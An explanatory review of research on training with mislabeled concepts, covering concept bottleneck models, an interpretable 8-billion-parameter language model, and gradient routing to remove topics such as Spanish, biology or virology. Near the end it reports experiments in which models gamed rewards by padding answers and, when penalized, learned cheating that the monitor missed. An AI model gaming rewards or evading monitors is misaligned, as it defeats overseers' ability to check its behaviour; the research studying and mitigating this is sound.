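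Park and colleagues tried *sharpness-aware minimization*, which looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. It raised bird accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. It also added 4.7 points with no labels flipped, so much of the gain seems to come from a general improvement in training.

The team ranked each photo's concepts by how unsure the model was and replaced the most uncertain predictions with the true values. At a 20% flip rate, correcting ten concepts this way raised accuracy to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten random ones. Adding sharpness-aware minimization raised it to 85.1%, but at a 40% flip rate the combination reached only 12.4%. The method also requires someone to supply ten correct answers for every photo, which would be impractical for a chatbot with millions of users.

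Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the loss instead, adapting a method for training language models on human preferences. For each concept, the model draws a guess from its predicted probabilities. Training changes nothing if the guess matches the label, but otherwise it treats the label as preferable and moves the model toward it.

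Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the label. The ordinary loss pulls the model toward the label with strength $1-p$. Under the new loss, an update happens only when the guess differs, which has probability $1-p$, so the average strength is

$$(1-p)^2 .$$

Penaloza and colleagues use the fact that $(1-p)^2$ is never larger than $1-p$ to prove that wrong labels distort each training step less. But the pull of correct labels shrinks too. If the model is 90% sure that a concept is present, a wrong label's pull falls from 0.9 to 0.81, while a correct label's falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The wrong label's pull is then 81 times the correct label's, up from 9 times.

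The same formula shows where training settles. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on otherwise identical photos are wrong, the ordinary loss leads to a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ for the correct answer. The new loss leads to a probability $q$ with

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} .$$

With 20% of labels wrong, the model still favors the right answer, but with 67% confidence instead of 80%. This lower confidence fits the researchers' finding that the model's uncertainty is a better guide to which concepts a person should correct. The experiments therefore support the new loss more strongly than the proof does.

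Those experiments used joint training and correct species labels. In one series, the team flipped each concept label independently at rates from 10% to 40%, and the new loss reduced the damage. Another series imitated realistic confusions by swapping labels within groups of related concepts, such as marking red wings as brown. For the birds, the results were:

| Groups with an error | Species correct, ordinary loss | Species correct, new loss | Concept AUROC, ordinary loss | Concept AUROC, new loss |
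|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The new loss almost completely protected the species answers but only slightly slowed the decline of the concepts. On the animal photos, its concept AUROC with 40% labeling errors was 0.89, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary loss. The 0.89 is hard to trust, because the new loss scored only 0.85 with 30% errors, and more errors shouldn't improve the concepts.

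Penaloza and colleagues also varied the error rate with the original annotators' confidence, from 10% for the most confident labels to 40% for the least confident. This is closer to mislabeling the ambiguous examples in a safety set. The new loss gave 79.3% species accuracy and a concept AUROC of 0.91, compared with 73.3% and 0.88 for the ordinary loss.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

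In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size on standard benchmarks, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Just before the model chooses a token, it replaces its activation vector with a sum:

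$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}=\sum_{i} k_i\mathbf{K}_i+\hat{\mathbf{u}}+\mathbf{r}.$$

Each named concept $i$ has a learned direction $\mathbf{K}_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Changing $k_i$ steers the model. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ combines further directions that have no names, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the remainder. The final step is linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a token's score, but this doesn't guarantee that the concept's name is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also carries hidden information about gender.

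Models, not people, labeled the training text. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and an open language model from Mistral attached descriptive tags to them. Software grouped similar tags, and the language model named each group. After removing incoherent groups and merging duplicates, the team had about 33,600 concepts. It added short fixed lists for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to alignment. It then trained a smaller model on 2.3 million passages to recognize the concepts, and this annotator labeled about 11 billion passages.

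To check the labels, the team had a language model rate 4.93 million of the annotator's labels on passages it had not trained on, from 1 to 5, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. The average rating was 2.94, and 95.5% of passages averaged at least 2. But a passage can have a wrong label and still average above 2. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 1 average 3, even though the label rated 1 is wrong.

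People rated samples of 50 passages from the earlier stages and gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model did. In a separate study, people rated how well names fit the words typical of 34 concepts, giving machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50. This study supports the choice of names, but it doesn't show that the annotator attached them to the right passages.

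The ratings also cover only concepts that the annotator assigned, so they don't count the ones it missed. Missed labels matter because the concept loss treats an unassigned concept as absent. Madsen and colleagues combine the strengths $k_{i,t}$ at the masked tokens $t$ of a passage, which the model has to fill in, into one probability that the concept appears:

$$k_i^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{i,t}).$$

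When a passage contains a concept but lacks its label, training pushes the unit's predicted probability of that concept toward zero. If the annotator misses 60% of the passages that contain the concept, and the model can't distinguish them from the labeled ones, the best-fitting probability for such a passage is only 40%. If the annotator instead misses every passage of one kind, such as deception through partial truths, the unit learns not to respond to that kind.

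An overall score is especially uninformative about safety, because only about eight of the 33,732 labels belong to the alignment list. All of them could be poor without noticeably changing the average. A developer who wanted to rely on one of these labels would have to check it separately, including on passages without the label.

### From birds to deception

The image results don't provide error rates that a safety team can treat as acceptable. In Locatello and colleagues' pictures, the properties vary independently and change what the picture looks like, so learning to reconstruct the pictures strongly encourages an autoencoder to store those properties, even without labels. By contrast, whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes, so the same words can be honest or deceptive. Pretraining may still give a language model a clear representation of deception, but the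 picture experiments can't show this.

The bird studies are also very different from a set of 32 requests. They have hundreds of thousands of concept labels, and researchers can check the units against a detailed answer key. Park and colleagues expect their main findings to carry over to language models, because predicting concepts first and answers second works the same way for any kind of data. They add that researchers have not yet systematically built datasets with concept labels for language models.

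The gap between how accurately a model answers and how well its named units track their concepts is more likely to carry over to other settings than any particular threshold, because it results from training the answers and units together. In the bird experiments with the new loss, concept AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.70 while species accuracy fell by only two points. A developer who tested the named unit directly could usually detect a drop of that size with 16 carefully labeled examples per class.

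## Can training be arranged so that missed labels do little harm?

Training can be arranged this way to some extent, at least when the aim is to keep a model from learning a topic. A developer reserves part of the model for the topic and later deletes that part, whereas concept bottleneck models keep their named units. Examples labeled with the topic may change only the reserved part. Examples about the topic that lack the label also change mostly that part. In one test, a model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, and after the deletion its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of Spanish. False labels are harder to recover from. The tests also used far more labels than the small sets discussed so far, usually many thousands.

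### Choosing which part learns

For each training example, a network computes a gradient by working backward from its error, layer by layer. The gradient determines how every parameter changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to block parts of this backward calculation for chosen examples. If $g_i(v)$ is the gradient of example $i$ at some point $v$ in the network, and the points $u$ come directly after it, then

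$$g_i(v)=\sum_u \alpha^{\,i}_{vu}\;g_i(u)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Ordinary training sets every $\alpha$ to 1. Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 stops the example from changing the model through that path. The model still uses the whole network to make its prediction.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one entry of the activation vector in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was most closely tied to "California", but it was also tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not restricted the gradient for those words. Raising the entry's value made the model write about California.

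Cloud and colleagues call this spread *absorption* and suggest that it happens in three steps. First, the labeled examples create features in the reserved part that are useful for a broader topic. These features then help the model predict related unlabeled examples. Since the model already predicts those examples well, the rest of the network has little left to learn from them.

Researchers tested this on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to a small model, routed the training updates from labeled forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When some forest stories were unlabeled, this method reduced the model's skill at forest stories more than filtering out the labeled ones before training. However, the model also got worse at other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it got.

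A comparison method failed as soon as any labels were missing. It sent labeled forest stories through one module and all other stories through another. The forest module couldn't absorb unlabeled forest stories because they never reached it.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. Before training, they reserve a few neurons and attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) in every layer. Then they sort the training text into three groups:

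| Training text | Reserved part while predicting | What the text may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the topic | on | only the reserved part |
| Unlabeled | on | the whole model |
| Labeled as something else | off | only the rest of the model |

For the first group, the algorithm computes the full gradient and then sets it to zero for every parameter outside the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked gradients midway through the backward calculation, which also distorted the updates to other layers and let labeled text change some parameters that survived the deletion. Training on the third group teaches the model to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer sets all reserved parameters to zero.

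### How much gets through

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, then tried to remove the Spanish from the models. The largest model had 64 million parameters, and the team reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each of its layers. They moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group, which also held most of the English ones.

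They defined *leakage* by comparison with ordinary models trained on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in the training data}} .$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore $965{,}000/144{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on any Spanish that the filter misses.

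Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. With 40% unlabeled, 2% leakage corresponds to about 5.7 million tokens.

Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues see this as a promising contrast with data poisoning, where a roughly constant number of bad documents is enough to poison a model of any size. But leakage is a share, and the largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so it would learn less Spanish in total only if its leakage were less than about an eighth of the smallest model's. The larger models also had more labeled stories, so the trend may not come from model size alone.

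The method made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

### Why unlabeled examples end up in the reserved part

If absorption works as described, unlabeled Spanish should mainly change the reserved part. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with complete labels, gave it new stories without masking, and measured the size of each part's gradient relative to its parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved part than in the rest of the model, and English stories produced smaller ones.

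The evidence is weaker for the part that survives. Spanish stories produced gradients there almost as large as English ones did, so gradient size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients also matters.

A simple model shows how absorption could reinforce itself. Let $a$ be the reserved part's contribution to the model's Spanish and $b$ the contribution of the rest, with $a+b=1$ once the model has learned all it can. In a layered network, a weight's gradient is multiplied by the weights it connects to, so a part that already responds to Spanish learns faster. If a share $m$ of the Spanish is unlabeled, we can write

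$$\frac{da}{dt}=a\,(1-a-b),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=m\,b\,(1-a-b).$$

All the Spanish text changes $a$, but only the unlabeled share, $m$, changes $b$. The solution is $b=b_0\,(a/a_0)^m$, where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting values. If both start at 0.01 and 20% of the Spanish is unlabeled, the surviving part ends up with 2.5% of the skill. If half is unlabeled, it ends up with 9.5%. With filtering, the model could instead learn all its Spanish from the text the filter missed.

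Later work casts some doubt on the gradient evidence. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. They call their own evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory tests the gradients did not separate as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found. They suggest that unlabeled examples may do less harm for another reason, which is that the reserved part may already make the model likely to give such answers, so the examples cause only small updates anywhere. The simple model includes both effects, since $1-a-b$ shrinks while $a$ outgrows $b$.

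### Biology on Wikipedia

In the Spanish test, the researchers created the labeling errors themselves. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles labeled as biology made up 3.7% of the text, but other articles may also contain biology. For example, an article about a disease may explain how cells work.

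They compared selective masking with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of article equally well. A high number means the method removed much of the knowledge.

| Articles | Selective masking | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
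|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Selective masking removed the most biology knowledge. The masked model performed on biology like an ordinary model after about 1% of its training, compared with 4% or 5% for the filtered models. On general topics, masking wasted about 5% of the computation, while the filtered models improved because the freed training time went to other articles.

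The figure of 38% for related subjects suggests that absorption also removes harmless knowledge. The figure was only 7% when biology articles alone were removed, so the reserved part probably absorbed a good deal of medicine and chemistry too. "Oregon" and "Texas" had followed "California" in the same way. The model can treat a topic's missed examples and harmless related material much alike.

The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore. When Shilov and colleagues trained the models on biology again, the masked model needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with an ordinary model, the same as after broad filtering. A model that had learned biology and then had it removed by a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, so the results don't directly show what the models could still do with biology.

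### Missing labels and false labels

A dangerous example that is missing its label stays in the unlabeled group, where the reserved part of the model can still absorb it. If a harmless example is wrongly labeled dangerous, the part of the model that is kept learns nothing from it. Filtering also loses such an example, because it discards the text.

Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the Spanish test. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier found every Spanish story, and its advantage was especially large when the classifier found 40% to 80% of them. Masking usually left the model worse at English than filtering did, but this gap narrowed as the classifier got worse.

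Spanish made up about 61% of the tokens, so these results may not apply to rare topics, where false labels can outnumber correct ones, as with rare features in the bird photos. If a topic makes up 4% of the text, and a classifier finds 80% of it but wrongly flags 20% of everything else, only 14% of the flagged text is on topic. The reserved part would then learn mostly from harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a real classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

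The Spanish test left out a third kind of error, in which a dangerous example is labeled "something else". The reserved part is off while the model learns from such an example, so the surviving part learns all of it. In the Spanish test, every story with a missing label went into the unlabeled group, and the group labeled as English contained only English. A developer who is unsure about an example is therefore better off leaving it unlabeled, because the reserved part can then absorb it if it is dangerous, and the rest of the model can still learn from it if it is harmless.

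### When the missed examples have something in common

Shilov and colleagues removed the labels from randomly chosen Spanish stories. Ward and colleagues studied missed labels that follow a pattern. Their models could earn rewards by cheating, and an automatic monitor recognized only some forms of cheating. Training on flagged answers changed only a removable add-on, while training on unflagged answers could also change a second add-on that the developers kept.

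In most tests, deleting the removable add-on stopped nearly all cheating, including the forms the monitor couldn't detect. When the researchers used the same monitor to penalize cheating instead, the models learned to cheat in ways it missed.

The method's success depended on which forms of cheating the monitor detected. In one arithmetic task, a small model could earn extra reward by adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" to its answers. The method worked when the monitor detected "indeed" but not the other words. When the monitor detected only the other words, the model still added words of both kinds about 60% of the time after the deletion. Most of the model's padded answers before training had contained "indeed", so this monitor probably missed the most common form of cheating.

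The same could happen if annotators label requests about malware but miss every request about poisons. The reserved part would absorb the poison requests only if the model handles both kinds of request similarly.

### Could a wrong early label become permanent?

Absorption might also make an early mistake last. Cloud and colleagues note that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it. Suppose the first labels wrongly mark harmless "kill" questions as dangerous, so the reserved part learns to answer them. In the simple model, $a$ rises to 0.99 while $b$ stays at 0.01. If later "kill" questions have no labels, the rest of the network never learns the skill, because the model already answers them well and $1-a-b$ is close to zero. Deleting the reserved part would then remove the model's ability to answer these harmless questions.

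Correct labels could repair this. Labeling a "kill" question as harmless switches the reserved part off, which exposes how little the rest of the model has learned, and $b$ starts to grow. By this reasoning, the repair requires labeling some of the affected questions as harmless, as well as no longer making the mistake.

This prediction comes from a very simple model and may not hold in a real network. Shilov and colleagues kept their error rates constant throughout training, so their results don't show whether early errors do more damage than late ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same wrong labels to one model in the first tenth of training and to another in the last tenth, then comparing what each loses after the deletion.

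### A separate module for each topic

Sometimes a developer wants to keep the reserved knowledge for trusted users, such as virologists. Shilov and colleagues' standard version is poorly suited to this because the model learns little biology even before the deletion. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each of four topics its own removable module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code.

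Labeled virology text always updates the virology module, and in the main experiments it also updated the shared network about half the time. On general text, the algorithm sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared network learns to work with or without it. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model.

The team trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, deleting modules removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. Training separate filtered models for the five versions they compared would have taken five times as much compute. But the team assumed that every label was accurate, so these experiments don't show whether missing labels do less harm in larger models.

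Roland and colleagues tested missing labels only at 400 million parameters, by removing the labels from half of all training text. Unlabeled text passed through all four modules and could update everything. After the researchers deleted the modules, the model predicted text on the four topics as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Some of that 60% is probably general language skill, which the model can learn from any text. On general text, the modular model reached 96% and the filtered one 99%.

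To get good results with missing labels, the team had to make the modules much smaller, and they deleted all four at once. In a summary of the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues write that modules unrelated to a text learned far less from it than the relevant module did. Deleting all four together can't confirm this. If the cybersecurity module had absorbed unlabeled virology, a developer who removed only the virology module would leave that knowledge in place. The team attributes the result to absorption but didn't investigate absorption directly.

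Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that no Claude model uses the method and that the tests measured only how well models predict text.

### Incomplete labels can still be plentiful

These experiments don't show that 32 labels are enough to confine a topic to a reserved part of the model, because they all had far more labels, even with many missing. In the Spanish test with 20% of the labels missing, about 1.7 million Spanish stories were still labeled. In the test by Roland and colleagues, about 10 million tokens per topic, or roughly 10,000 passages, kept their labels. Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to move around a small grid with only 1% of the destinations labeled, but it made at least ten million attempts, so it still had on the order of 100,000 labels.

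In an experiment that needed very few human decisions, Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "cell", and routed every occurrence in the training text of a 700-million-parameter model. They deleted the reserved neurons, briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair it, and then tried to restore its knowledge of biology with two example texts. Its loss on biology texts relevant to weapons was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation barely changed the 0.18 increase, so the effect had spread beyond those tokens.

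But a rule like this makes systematic errors, such as routing "cell" in texts about prisons and phones. Before the repair, the deletion had damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of the biology texts. Someone with a few dozen labels could instead train a classifier on them and use it to label the rest of the data. If the classifier misses examples at random, the reserved part may absorb many of them. But if it has learned to flag the word "kill", it will put the same false label on thousands of harmless examples.
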